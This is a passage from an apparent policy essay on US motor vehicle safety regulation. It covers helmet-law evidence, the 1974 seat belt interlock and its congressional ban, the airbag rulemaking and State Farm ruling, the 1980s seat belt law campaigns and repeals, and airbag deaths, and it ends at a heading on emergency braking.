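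Estimates from studies that follow many states over many years vary. Dee estimated that universal laws reduce deaths by 27 percent. Reason's *Motorcycle Helmet Laws Save Lives, but Not Very Many* reports a 2007 study that found death rates 11.1 percent lower under universal laws and no benefit from partial ones. On that estimate, universal laws in the other 31 states would have prevented 135 deaths in 2004, which the magazine considered a handful per state. The predicted reduction from raising Arkansas's helmet use from 52 percent back to 97 is 21 percent, about midway between the two estimates.

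The Community Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of prevention experts, reviewed this research in 2014. Its *Recommendation Regarding Universal Motorcycle Helmet Laws* cites "strong evidence" that universal laws increase helmet use, reduce deaths and injuries, and are substantially more effective than partial laws or none. Researchers disagree much more about the size of the effect than about its direction.

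### Do helmets make riders careless, or hurt their necks?

In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safety equipment by driving less carefully, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Economists call this risk compensation. A rider who feels safe in a helmet might go faster, and one who takes it off might slow down. The two-person comparison can't detect this, because both people are on the same motorcycle at the same speed. The 37 percent is the effect of a helmet once a crash happens, so a law could achieve less if it led to more crashes.

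Studies of helmet laws include any change in how riders behave, so they can test whether riders compensate for wearing a helmet by taking more risks. If riders compensated fully, passing a law would not reduce deaths and repealing one would not raise them. Dee's 27 percent is larger than the change in helmet use would normally produce, which suggests little compensation. The 11.1 percent estimate is smaller and allows for some. In Michigan, steady deaths might mean that bareheaded riders took more care, but then head injuries should have stayed steady too, and they did not. None of this rules out partial compensation, but the Florida and Arkansas results are close to those of a formula that assumes no compensation, which suggests that it is not large.

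Riders have long claimed that helmets injure the neck. A 2008 Cochrane review, which pooled the best available studies, found too little evidence to tell, but later research suggests the opposite. *Fact and Fiction Regarding Motorcycle Helmet Use, Associated Injuries, and Related Costs* cites an analysis of 62,480 collisions in which 3.5 percent of helmeted riders and 4.4 percent of unhelmeted riders had injuries to the cervical spine, the part in the neck. A smaller study of 713 injured riders found that helmets at least halved the risk. Ultimate Motorcycling, which was skeptical of the IIHS death toll, also reported a Wisconsin study in which severe neck injuries were about twice as common without a helmet.

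The claim that helmet laws save lives partly by putting people off riding is harder to dismiss. IIHS lists a 38 percent fall in deaths after California's 1992 law. That is more than helmets could achieve even if nobody had worn one before, so something else must have contributed, and a drop in riding is an obvious candidate. Some studies of repeal also found that registrations rose afterwards, which fits the claim, although registrations were rising nearly everywhere. In Michigan, ABATE accepted that helmet laws deter riders when it promised that repeal would bring in touring riders.

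Whether deaths avoided because people gave up riding should count in favor of the law is partly a question of values. Someone who sells their motorcycle is alive but has lost something they enjoyed, and the law was meant to make riding safer, not to reduce it. A defender of helmet laws who relies on the 37 percent estimate avoids this problem but claims a smaller benefit.

### What legislators did with the numbers

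The Transportation Department published the Arkansas and Texas results in September 2000, two months after Florida's exemption took effect. Studies of Kentucky and Louisiana were available by the end of 2003. Michigan, Missouri and Nebraska later repealed their universal laws. Missouri and Nebraska did so after the Task Force had made its recommendation.

When Nebraska's legislature voted for repeal in 2023, it had the state transportation department's *Nebraska Motorcycle Information Packet*, which included material on the rise in deaths in Missouri, insurance payouts in Michigan and the effect of helmets on neck injuries. Evidence that helmets work did not answer the riders' main argument, which was about who should decide whether to wear one. The Motorcycle Riders Foundation's *2024 Traffic Fatality Data* calls the latest death toll "historically high" and concludes that riders need more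 safety work and education.

The evidence may have done more to stop repeal bills than to change minds after a repeal. Nobody has counted the repeal bills that died in committee after a trauma surgeon testified. Maryland still has its universal law, but it is unclear whether the testimony in January 2026 helped preserve it.

Louisiana restored its universal helmet law in 2004, after motorcycle deaths had doubled. At least half of that increase probably had little to do with helmet use. Olsen and colleagues note that the state's death rate did not return to its old level after the law was restored, which is consistent with other causes still contributing.

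## The 1974 seat belt interlock and the law that banned it

Motorcyclists spent years organizing against helmet laws, but drivers got rid of the seat belt interlock 14 months after it became compulsory, largely by writing angry letters.

### How the device worked

Starting August 15, 1973, NHTSA required an interlock on every new passenger car without automatic crash protection, which meant nearly all 1974 models. *Buckling Up* (2004), a Transportation Research Board report by a National Academies panel, describes how the interlock worked.

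1. The system detected that somebody was sitting in a front seat.
2. It then checked that seat's belt, which had to be latched or at least drawn out more than four inches from its stowed position.
3. The order counted. A belt that was already buckled when the person sat down did not satisfy the system.
4. If any occupied front seat failed the check, the engine would not start.
5. If someone unfastened a belt during the trip, a warning sounded.

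NHTSA meant the interlock to be temporary. Only 12 to 15 percent of people wore the belts in their cars, and the agency preferred passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without any action by them. But these were at an early stage, and the public and politicians disliked them. From 1972, carmakers could instead install a buzzer and flashing light that ran for at least a minute if someone drove off unbelted, and almost all of them did. Owners soon learned to silence the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it. When passive restraints were delayed further, NHTSA turned to the interlock, whose fixed order of steps was supposed to defeat both tricks.

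### One trial, in rental cars

The panel found only one study on interlocks that NHTSA had funded before requiring them. For that study, Cohen and Brown compared belt use in rental cars in 1973. Drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars with no reminder, on about 50 percent in cars with either of two buzzer systems, and on 56 percent in cars with a buzzer and an interlock. The difference between the buzzers and the interlock was not statistically significant.

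About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. Drivers who had tried the more demanding systems liked them less and were more likely to say so. People have little reason to tamper with a car they will return in a few days, so the trial probably overstated how well these devices would work in people's own cars. IIHS researchers had already seen a sign of this when they compared privately owned 1972 cars with and without the buzzer and found no significant difference in belt use.

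NHTSA therefore learned from the trial, before the rule took effect, that the interlock might be little more effective than a buzzer and that many owners intended to disable it.

### What happened to belt use

The first warning was wrong, at least initially. In 1975 Leon Robertson reported on drivers' belt use at 138 sites in and around six cities.

| Cars observed | Lap and shoulder belt | Lap belt only | Any belt |
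|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 models, no reminder | | | 23% |
| 1972 models, buzzer and light | | | 25% |
| 1973 models, buzzer and light | 7% | 21% | 28% |
| 1974 models, interlock | 48% | 11% | 59% |

NHTSA's survey in 19 cities showed a similar difference, with 28 percent of drivers belted in 1973 models and 67 percent in 1974 models.

The formula used earlier for helmets gives a rough estimate of the effect on deaths. The panel estimated that belts are about 45 percent effective for people in the front seats of cars. If belt use rises from 28 to 59 percent, deaths per crash are multiplied by (1 − 0.45 × 0.59) / (1 − 0.45 × 0.28), or about 0.84. That means 16 percent fewer deaths among front-seat occupants of those cars for as long as the interlock stays connected.

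The real figure could have been higher or lower. Most belted drivers of 1973 cars wore only a lap belt, which probably protects less well, so the 1974 cars may have gained more than the formula implies. But they may have gained less, because drivers who refuse belts crash more often. Around 2000, when observers saw about 75 percent of people wearing belts, only about 40 percent of drivers in severe crashes wore them.

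The gain did not last, because many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock. Robertson's *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock* found that about two thirds of drivers of 1976 models wore no belt. The results were similar for 1974 and 1975 models, many of which had left the factory with interlocks. If belt use in the interlock cars fell to about a third, the same formula gives less than 3 percent fewer deaths than it does at 28 percent belt use.

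Drivers of the interlock cars also seem to have formed no lasting habit of wearing belts. Drivers of 1976 models, which were built after the ban, wore belts about as often as they did. More than three quarters of drivers in pre-1974 cars were unbelted. Drivers of the newer cars wore belts somewhat more often, but those cars also had more comfortable belts.

### What Congress banned

The Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974 became law on October 27, 1974. The law gave NHTSA 60 days to rewrite its standard and required the new version to take effect within 120 days. It also did much more than remove the interlock.

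- NHTSA could no longer require an interlock, or accept one as a way of meeting a federal standard.
- The same prohibition covered any buzzer that sounded for longer than the eight seconds after the driver turned the key.
- If NHTSA wanted to require something other than belts, such as airbags, it had to send the standard to Congress. The standard would fail if both houses voted against it within 60 days of continuous session.
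- Dealers and repair shops could disconnect interlocks and buzzers already on the road, although the law newly forbade them to disable other required safety equipment.

The act that freed drivers from the interlock also put more duties on manufacturers. It required them to repair safety defects without charge, ordered new standards for school buses, and doubled the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations to $800,000.

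President Gerald Ford, in *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School Bus Safety Amendments* (1974), said that the interlock had a "laudable goal" but was "intensely unpopular with the American motorist." He called it an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual," but also urged everyone to buckle up. Riders' groups took much the same position on helmets.

### Irritation without an organization

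The history writer Roos (2020), in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire as a Violation of Personal Freedom*, quotes the Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw as saying that Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor fired. Mashaw gives no count, but the comparison suggests that members of Congress received many complaints about the interlock.

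These drivers did not need a group like ABATE to rouse them. They had just spent a lot of money on a car, and they ran into the rule every time they tried to start it. Judging by belt use in 1973 models, about seven in ten buyers of a 1974 car did not normally wear a belt. By Olson's reasoning, none of them should have bothered to write, but a letter takes little effort, and an angry person may write one simply to complain.

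The design also annoyed some belt wearers. Nobody could idle the engine or move the car a few yards without buckling up, and the seat sensors were unreliable. Many belt wearers buckle up after starting the car, and General Motors later told the panel that 70 percent of motorists did so. The interlock would not let them start the car first, even if they always buckled up by the end of the driveway.

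Few people had reason to defend the interlock. NHTSA itself regarded it as a substitute for something better, and Robertson wanted automatic protection and belt laws. A 1978 national survey for NHTSA found that the public preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over policies that "force" behavior through fines for not wearing a belt or devices like the interlock.

Mass irritation of this kind works quickly, but it probably depends on how many people feel it at once. Helmet laws could survive for decades while riders organized because most voters never noticed them, whereas drivers noticed the interlock immediately. The anger should also shrink as the required behavior becomes normal. Now that most front-seat occupants wear belts, an interlock that let people start the engine first would bother far fewer drivers than the 1974 version did.

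### Intrusiveness, acceptance and real effect

Congress later asked for a study of whether technology could raise belt use. The resulting Transportation Research Board report, *Buckling Up*, focuses on the problem that more intrusive devices get more people to buckle up, but fewer people accept them. It ranks devices by how intrusive they are, from a brief light and chime, through louder and longer reminders, to interlocks that prevent the car from being used normally. Drivers who will not accept a device can disable it, buy a different car or complain to Congress. *Buckling Up* warns that in any of these cases the device's actual effect may fall to zero, whatever its potential.

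For the panel, NHTSA interviewed 89 part-time belt users and 17 people who rarely or never wore one, and held focus groups with regular users. Nearly two thirds of the part-time users found the longer reminders acceptable, and about 80 percent thought they would work. More than 85 percent of those asked thought an interlock on the gearshift would be effective, but fewer than half found it acceptable. Among the 17 who rarely or never buckled up, 71 percent rejected it, so the people with the most to gain from an interlock were the most likely to oppose it. The samples were small, and all the participants had recently bought a car or were about to.

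A rough calculation shows why a milder device can do more good over time. Suppose an interlock raises belt use by 31 percentage points, as Robertson's figures suggest, but owners disconnect it after two years. Each car then yields 62 point-years of extra belt use. A reminder that adds only 5 points but runs for the car's ten-year life yields 50. If Congress bans the interlock after one model year but not the reminder, the reminder produces more total belt use by the second model year, and its lead grows with each model year after that. The two-year and ten-year figures are assumptions, but the 5 points come from a study of a reminder Ford had introduced, which chimed on and off for up to five minutes. Researchers in Oklahoma observed belt use of 76 percent in cars that had it and 71 percent in similar Fords without it.

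The panel estimated that a 5-point gain in seat belt use nationwide would save at least 1,250 lives a year. It recommended that Congress lift the eight-second limit but saw no compelling need to end the ban on requiring interlocks. It would have reserved interlocks for groups such as teenagers and people convicted of drunk driving.

### How long the ban lasted

In place of the interlock, NHTSA required a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. The panel found no evidence to support that duration. When NHTSA tested the new warning on rental cars at the Phoenix airport in 1976, 13.1 percent of drivers with the warning wore seat belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers without any reminder. The agency knew within two years that its standard had no measurable effect, but the law prevented it from requiring a longer sound.

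Congress had thus removed a moderate measure, the longer buzzer, along with the extreme one, the interlock. How many deaths this caused is uncertain. Buzzers had done little to increase belt use in privately owned cars in 1972, so a longer one might have failed in 1975 as well. By the time Ford's reminder appeared, sensors were better and nearly every state required belt use, so the limit was probably causing more deaths than it had in 1975.

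Congress lifted some of the restrictions over the following decades. When it reorganized the statute in 1994, the U.S. Code dropped the congressional veto as obsolete. A highway law of July 2012 repealed the eight-second limit and ended the exemption that had let dealers disable the devices. It also allowed NHTSA to accept an interlock as a way of meeting a standard. But 52 years after the 1974 ban, the section of the U.S. Code headed *Nonuse of safety belts* still prohibits any standard that would "require" one.

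The 1974 law did not stop carmakers from installing interlocks or longer chimes voluntarily, but they mostly held back, for what the panel called perceived legal and marketing reasons. The head of NHTSA wrote to them in 2002 and 2003, urging them to follow Ford. After the 2012 change, General Motors offered a gearshift interlock only as an option on 2015 fleet vehicles, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Fleet managers can order such a device for employees even if they dislike it themselves.

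Recent trials suggest that caution was reasonable. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes one trial with drivers who wore belts only part of the time. Of the 16 who had a gearshift interlock, 6 sat on the belt, waited for the system to switch off or unbuckled during a trip at least once. The interlock group was still belted for 89 percent of its travel in the second week, compared with 69 percent for drivers with an ordinary reminder.

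*Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (IIHS, 2019) compares several systems with a brief intermittent chime. An interlock that limited the car to 15 miles per hour, a 100-second chime and a chime that never stopped each raised belt use by 30 to 34 percent, while a gearshift interlock raised it by 16 percent. Two drivers said the speed-limiting interlock had slowed the car suddenly because it mistook groceries or other objects for an unbelted passenger, and two felt that a sudden slowdown had almost caused a crash.

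Public opposition to interlocks may have softened since 1974. In *Consumer acceptance of enhanced seat belt reminders, a gearshift interlock*, Kidd and Singer (2019) asked drivers to try three reminders and three interlocks, and the drivers rated the interlocks no less acceptable for their own cars than the reminders. But they drove with each one only briefly, and in 1974 the trouble came from using the device every day. Kidd and Singer caution that the public may still find interlocks unacceptable.

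NHTSA replaced the 1974 warning in January 2025. *Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025), its final rule, requires a chime to sound for at least 30 seconds when an unbelted driver or front passenger starts a trip, and again for as long as that person stays unbelted above about 6 miles per hour. The agency wrote that a good warning "balances effectiveness and annoyance." It is also legally required to consider annoyance, because a federal appeals court held in 1979 that it "cannot fulfill its statutory responsibility unless it considers popular reaction."

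About 93 percent of 2022 models already had a front seat belt chime lasting at least 90 seconds, so NHTSA expects the new front-seat warnings to save only about 22 lives a year. IIHS calculated that persistent reminders could save nearly 1,500. It assumed that belt use would rise by 34 percent in every vehicle on the road, a figure taken from a few dozen part-time belt users with recent tickets, whereas NHTSA counted only the improvement over what carmakers already install.

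Carmakers petitioned for more time anyway, saying they needed to redesign instrument panels and check new software. NHTSA's interim final rule of April 2026 gave them until September 1, 2028. Until then, a carmaker can still meet the federal standard with a four-second chime.

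## Airbags, seat belt laws and the car industry's change of position

The interlock was a stopgap until carmakers could fit passive restraints, and the 1974 ban left open whether NHTSA would require them. Carmakers resisted such a requirement for most of the next two decades. Their main attempt to avoid it led to seat belt laws covering most Americans, and by the early 1990s they were using airbags to sell cars.

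### A rule that came and went

In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court's ruling on the dispute, Justice Byron White counted about 60 government notices on this one standard.

| Date | Decision on passive restraints |
|---|---|
| 1969 | Proposal to require them in new cars |
| 1972 | Requirement for the front seats of cars built after August 15, 1975 |
| 1975 | One-year delay |
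| December 1976 | Suspension, with a trial fleet planned instead |
| 1977 | New requirement, for large cars from the 1982 model year and all cars by 1984 |
| April 1981 | One-year delay for large cars |
| October 1981 | Repeal |

William Coleman, the Transportation Secretary who suspended the rule in 1976, thought passive restraints were workable and affordable but expected the public to resist them. He therefore arranged a trial, described in NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984). Ford agreed to build 140,000 cars with airbags and General Motors 300,000. Airbags across the whole front seat were expected to add $100 to the price of a car, and three insurers promised buyers 30 percent off their medical coverage. The next Secretary, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary and ordered passive restraints in all cars. His order released the companies from their promise, and they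 dropped the trial. General Motors had already stopped offering airbags as an option in 1976, so hardly any American drivers had one when Ronald Reagan took office in 1981.

Reagan's Transportation Secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rule in February 1981, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA gave a different reason when it repealed the rule that October. In 1977 it had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts, the cheapest device the rule allowed, in about 99 percent, and people could easily detach most of these belts. NHTSA no longer believed the rule would save many lives, and it did not want to impose costs of about $1 billion for so little benefit. It also feared that an expensive failure would turn the public against safety rules in general.

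### What the State Farm ruling requires

The insurer State Farm and an association of insurers sued. In June 1983 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that NHTSA had acted unlawfully, because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The agency still believed that airbags worked, so if detachable belts did not, the obvious remedy was to stop accepting them.

The justices split five to four over whether NHTSA had also dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Owners of Volkswagen Rabbits used manual belts 34 percent of the time and automatic ones 84 percent. NHTSA discounted this result because the automatic belts came with an interlock and the buyers were not typical. But in 1980 Chevettes, which had no interlock, belt use was 31 percent with manual belts and 70 percent with automatic ones. White accepted that NHTSA could doubt these surveys but thought it had overlooked inertia, because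 an automatic belt, unlike a manual one, keeps working on every trip until somebody disconnects it.

The ruling means that an agency must give reasons for repealing a rule, just as it must for adopting one. A court will normally overturn the decision if the agency did any of the following:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignored an important part of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence
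- reached a conclusion too implausible to count as expert judgment

The carmakers argued that courts should review the repeal of a rule as leniently as a decision not to issue one. Justice White answered that NHTSA had already judged that the rule served the law's purpose, so it had to explain why it had changed its mind.

The Court sent the question back to NHTSA without ordering anyone to install anything, and the agency could have repealed the rule again with better reasons. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on automatic belts, thought a change of administration was "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reassessing costs and benefits. The ruling also binds only agencies. Congress did not have to justify the interlock ban to a court, and state legislatures did not have to justify repealing helmet laws.

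Courts still test whether an agency's decision was arbitrary. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what a statute means, but Bolinder (2026) argues that judges should remain highly deferential when they apply this test.

### Elizabeth Dole's bargain

The administration, which had promised deregulation, now had to justify its repeal adequately or restore the rule. The Transportation Department suspended the requirement for a year, held hearings in three cities and received more than 7,800 comments. In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the new Transportation Secretary, restored the rule with an escape clause. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) sets out the terms.

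- Carmakers had to provide automatic protection in 10 percent of cars built after September 1, 1986. The share rose to 25 percent a year later, 40 percent the year after that, and every car from September 1, 1989.
- During the phase-in, a car that protected its driver with something other than automatic belts, such as an airbag, counted as one and a half cars.
- The whole requirement would lapse if, before April 1, 1989, states with two thirds of the US population passed seat belt laws that met federal conditions.

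The department believed that well-enforced belt laws would save the most lives soonest, at almost no cost, because cars already had belts. But the escape clause made those laws a substitute for automatic protection. NHTSA's estimates of the extra lives saved each year give a rough sense of the trade-off.

| Policy | Extra lives saved a year |
|---|---|
| Airbags in all cars, with nobody wearing a lap belt | 3,780 to 8,630 |
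| Automatic belts in all cars, 20 percent of people using them | 520 to 980 |
| Automatic belts in all cars, 70 percent using them | 5,030 to 7,510 |
| Belt laws covering 67 percent of the population, 40 percent obeying | 1,900 to 2,410 |
| Belt laws covering 67 percent of the population, 70 percent obeying | 3,970 to 5,030 |

If the rule lapsed, belt laws might save 2,000 to 5,000 lives a year, while airbags might have saved as many as 8,600. But the rule also allowed automatic belts, and if carmakers chose those and most people detached them, it might save fewer than 1,000.

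The choice was simpler for carmakers. NHTSA expected front-seat airbags to add $320 to the price of a car and automatic belts $40, while the manufacturers estimated $800 for airbags. Americans were buying roughly 10 million new cars a year, so even on NHTSA's figures airbags would cost about $3.2 billion a year and automatic belts about $400 million. A state belt law would cost the companies only what they spent lobbying for it. Nader complained that Reagan preferred to regulate 150 million motorists rather than 15 carmakers.

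### Traffic Safety Now

The carmakers founded Traffic Safety Now to press for state belt laws. Senior executives from General Motors and Chrysler, including Lee Iacocca, lobbied state legislators, and one Illinois lawmaker told reporters that no bill had drawn such heavy lobbying in a long time. Roos also reports accusations that General Motors was threatening to keep its new Saturn plant out of states without a belt law. The company called the accusations "absolutely ridiculous." Nader pointed out in *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags* that in the late 1960s General Motors had opposed a requirement to install three-point belts.

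Supporters of the Massachusetts seat belt law spent as much as $400,000 on publicity in 1986. In the first half of 1985, an association of California insurers spent more than $280,000 lobbying for a California belt law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$36 Million Buys Clout in the Capitol*. These sums together exceed what the two national riders' groups spent on federal lobbying in an average year of the decade to 2012, even before adjusting for inflation.

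Only New York had a belt law when Dole announced the bargain. Time reported that 26 states had passed one by November 1986. In March 1987, after two repeals, belt laws covered about 70 percent of the population, according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*. When Traffic Safety Now closed in 1992, they covered 93 percent.

Seventy percent was already more than two thirds, but the requirement did not lapse because the escape clause counted only laws that met its conditions. These included a fine of at least $25, as Roos notes, and a provision letting courts reduce the damages owed to an injured person who had not worn a belt. Massachusetts set its fine at $15. Its law also required automatic protection in cars built after September 1989 and said it was not intended to end the federal rule, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Question 5*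 (1986). The California law that insurers backed also required automatic protection in new cars. People who wanted airbags could therefore support these belt laws without giving up airbags.

In a 1995 letter, NHTSA explained that no Secretary had ever ruled on whether enough states qualified, partly because too few had passed belt laws of any kind by April 1989. That is hard to reconcile with the 70 percent that the Justice Department had reported two years earlier. A more likely explanation, which the Justice Department noted, is that many of the laws might not have met the conditions. The rule took full effect in September 1989. The law professor Jerry Mashaw told Roos, "We ended up with both airbags and mandatory seat belt use laws."

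### The revolt of 1986

Massachusetts began fining people who didn't wear seat belts on January 1, 1986. Jerry Williams, a talk show host on the Boston station WRKO, attacked the law on the air every afternoon. Like many riders who opposed helmet laws, he objected to the compulsion rather than the equipment. Mental Floss' *When a Radio Host Led an Uprising Against Massachusetts’s Seat Belt Law* describes how a sign painter named Robert Ford set up a repeal committee, bikers from the Modified Motorcycle Association lobbied, and 1,000 volunteers were collecting signatures within a week. The petition needed 30,754 valid signatures to force a referendum and got about 44,000.

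Massachusetts voters repealed the state's seat belt law on November 4, 1986, by 892,580 votes to 769,806. That summer, 61 percent of respondents in a telephone survey had said they would vote to keep it. *Repeal of the Massachusetts Seat Belt Law* (Hingson, Levenson and colleagues, 1988) reports a second survey of most of the same people after the vote. Supporters and opponents had been equally likely to vote, but 15 percent of the supporters had switched sides, compared with 4 percent of the opponents.

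Those switches alone would have reduced support from 61 to about 53 percent, but the law won only 46 percent of the vote. Part of the remaining gap probably came from people who had refused to answer the summer survey, since they were more hostile to the law than those who answered. Polls on helmet laws may overstate support for the same reasons.

Voters in the four western counties, farthest from Boston, backed the law by 55 to 45 percent. That fits a campaign against the law run largely on a Boston radio station, but Cape Cod, which is much closer to Boston, also voted to keep the law.

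Nebraskans repealed their belt law on the same day by 268,127 votes to 266,944, according to Ballotpedia's *Nebraska Referendum 401, Mandatory Seat Belts Referendum (1986)*. The state did not allow campaigns to pay signature collectors, as a senator explained in a legislative debate, so the petitioners must have found many volunteers. In both states, repeal campaigners beat expensive campaigns that carmakers supported.

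Voters in North Dakota and Oregon also repealed belt laws in the 1980s. All four states later restored them (Cohen and Einav, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*). Massachusetts did so in 1994, when its belt use was about half the national rate. The legislature overrode Governor William Weld's veto and raised the fine to $25. It also barred courts from treating failure to wear a belt as negligence, according to the City of Somerville's *Question 2* (1994). Ford forced another referendum, but Williams did not lead the campaign this time, and 59.5 percent of voters chose to keep the law.

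The repeals may have had a lasting effect on belt use. Boston University (2001) reported that Massachusetts had the second-lowest rate in the country that year, above only North Dakota.

### Secondary enforcement and New Hampshire

Both Massachusetts laws relied on secondary enforcement, as Nebraska's helmet law now does. The Transportation Research Board found no other country with secondary belt laws. Secondary laws were a compromise that let a state require belts without giving the police a new reason to stop drivers.

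Secondary enforcement weakens a belt law. Cohen and Einav compared states from 1983 to 1997 and estimated that secondary laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points. They estimated an increase of about 22 points for primary laws, which let police stop a car for a belt violation alone. But a state with a secondary law could strengthen it later without winning the argument for a belt law again. Seventeen states had primary laws in 2002, and as many as 30 had them by 2010, according to *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 review. Helmet laws mostly changed in the other direction, from universal to partial.

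New Hampshire requires seat belts only for people under 18. Roos put belt use there at about 70 percent in 2020, compared with more than 90 percent nationally. The gap is close to the 22-point increase that Cohen and Einav attributed to a primary law. Still, 70 percent is five times the 1984 national rate, so much of the increase elsewhere might have happened without adult belt laws. *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom* cites an estimate that a belt law would save 10 to 20 people a year in New Hampshire.

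### Airbags become a selling point

Most carmakers first met Dole's rule with automatic belts, which buyers disliked. In the most common design, a motorized track moved the shoulder belt into place, but occupants had to fasten the lap belt themselves. People who forgot the lap belt could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. Many of the belts were also unreliable, and within a few years most manufacturers had gone back to ordinary belts and added a driver's airbag.

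*Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005) argues that airbags won out over automatic belts because customers believed airbags were safer. Albaum had been an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, and IIHS supported the book, but the change in what carmakers built fits this account. Ford and General Motors helped develop airbags, then opposed a requirement, and changed sides again when driver airbags proved popular in the early 1990s.

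Buyers might not have demanded airbags without the rule. It required carmakers to install some kind of automatic restraint, and the extra credit for airbags during the phase-in made them a more attractive choice. The federal government also ordered 5,000 Fords with driver airbags in 1985. In Europe, Canada and Australia, airbags spread through customer demand alone, but Albaum attributes that demand to the favorable experience in the United States.

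In 1991 Congress required airbags by statute and ended the option of using automatic belts instead, so NHTSA could no longer repeal the airbag requirement on its own. Congress also required carmakers to tell owners that an airbag supplements a seat belt and does not replace it. In the same law, it declared that it was in the public interest for every state to adopt and enforce a seat belt law.

### The people whom airbags killed

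An airbag has to fill in a fraction of a second, so it strikes anyone sitting too close with great force. NHTSA's crash test required carmakers to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-per-hour crash, which called for a more powerful bag. Dole's department knew of the danger in 1984, when it cited the difficulty of protecting small children who were out of position as one reason not to require airbags in every car.

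By April 2000 NHTSA's investigators had confirmed that airbags had killed 158 people, 92 of them children. Many of the victims were not wearing seat belts, and many were in crashes slow enough that they would otherwise have survived. NHTSA later estimated that airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Nearly nine in ten of them died in vehicles from model years before 1998.

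After these deaths, the carmakers joined insurers and safety groups in urging parents to put children in the back seat, and they helped develop standards for safer bags. They did not use the deaths to attack the requirement. NHTSA ordered warning labels, and in 1997 it changed its test so that carmakers could use less powerful bags. From 1998 it also let some owners, such as people who had to carry an infant in the front seat, have an on-off switch installed.

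In May 2000 NHTSA issued a rule for advanced airbags, which added tests with dummies of several sizes to reduce the risk to small women and young children. The rule had to balance their safety against that of unbelted adults. NHTSA considered two maximum speeds for the unbelted crash test and chose the lower, 25 miles per hour, because it was unsure how the new technology would perform (Federal Register, 2000).

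Parents of children killed by airbags had a stronger grievance than riders had against helmet laws, because a device the government required had killed someone who had accepted no risk. But the 1991 statute, the sales appeal of airbags and the number of people they had saved were all reasons to repair the rule rather than repeal it. Airbags saved about 8,400 people between 1987 and 2001, roughly 50 for each death NHTSA had confirmed by 2000.

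### Lives saved

NHTSA estimates that seat belts saved about 374,000 lives from 1975 through 2017, the latest year in its published totals, and that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 from 1987 through 2017. In 2017 alone, belts saved an estimated 14,955 people and airbags 2,790. Observed belt use rose from about 14 percent in 1984 to 75 percent in 2002 and 92 percent in 2022.

The totals come from a calculation like the one for helmets and may be too high. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered pedestrians or cyclists by driving less carefully, so risk compensation does not seem to explain the difference.

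Airbags have also saved fewer lives than their early supporters expected. In 1977 NHTSA thought that passive restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and even the lowest figure in its 1984 range for airbags was 3,780. Airbags fell short partly because most people now wear belts, which leaves fewer lives for airbags to save. They were also less effective than NHTSA had assumed. In 1984 it estimated that an airbag without a belt would cut the risk of death by 20 to 40 percent, but by 1999 its estimate was about 10 percent. Carmakers were right that belts mattered more than airbags, although they had a financial interest in saying so.

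### Why belt laws held and helmet laws fell

The carmakers' money helps to explain why belt laws spread so quickly, but not why they lasted. The laws stayed in force after the April 1989 deadline passed, when the companies lost their main reason to pay. Many states quickly dropped their helmet laws after Congress removed the pressure behind them in 1976.

Federal pressure on states lasted longer for belt laws than for helmet laws. A 1991 law penalized states that lacked either a universal helmet law or a belt law, and in 1995 Congress dropped only the helmet penalty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *23 C.F.R. Part 1215* (1993) still provided for the transfer of highway money in states without belt laws after it was amended in 1996. The belt penalty was mild, and 45 states had belt laws by November 1993, about when it began, so it cannot have produced most of those laws, though it may have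 discouraged repeal.

Habit may matter more. People who buckle up without thinking lose nothing under a belt law, so fewer people have a grievance as more of them get used to wearing belts. Surveys before the 1981 repeal found that 20 to 40 percent of the public opposed wearing manual belts, while most of the others who didn't wear them forgot or found them a nuisance. Many riders, by contrast, still dislike helmets after years of wearing them. But habit does not explain the 1994 vote in Massachusetts, where a clear majority upheld the belt law although only about a third of people had been wearing belts a year earlier.

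Opponents of belt laws were also organized differently from opponents of helmet laws. Helmet laws were usually repealed by legislatures after riders' groups had lobbied for years, often despite polls showing public support for the laws. Voters repealed belt laws in referendums soon after they passed, because a majority disliked them. Once that majority was gone, unbelted drivers had no clubs or annual rallies to sustain the opposition, and no equivalent of ABATE to find a sponsor for a new repeal bill each session. The Massachusetts campaign depended heavily on one radio host and faded when he stepped back.

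The lack of organized opposition seems the best of these explanations for why so few belt laws were repealed after the 1980s, but it is hard to separate from the small burden the laws impose. Drivers may never have formed a group like ABATE because buckling up bothers most of them so little.

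## Required automation in cars and trucks today

Airbags work without the driver's help but never overrule the driver. Newer devices can do so by braking when the driver has not or by holding a truck below a set speed. If carmakers build the technology that Congress ordered in 2021, it would also stop a drunk person from driving away.

### Emergency braking

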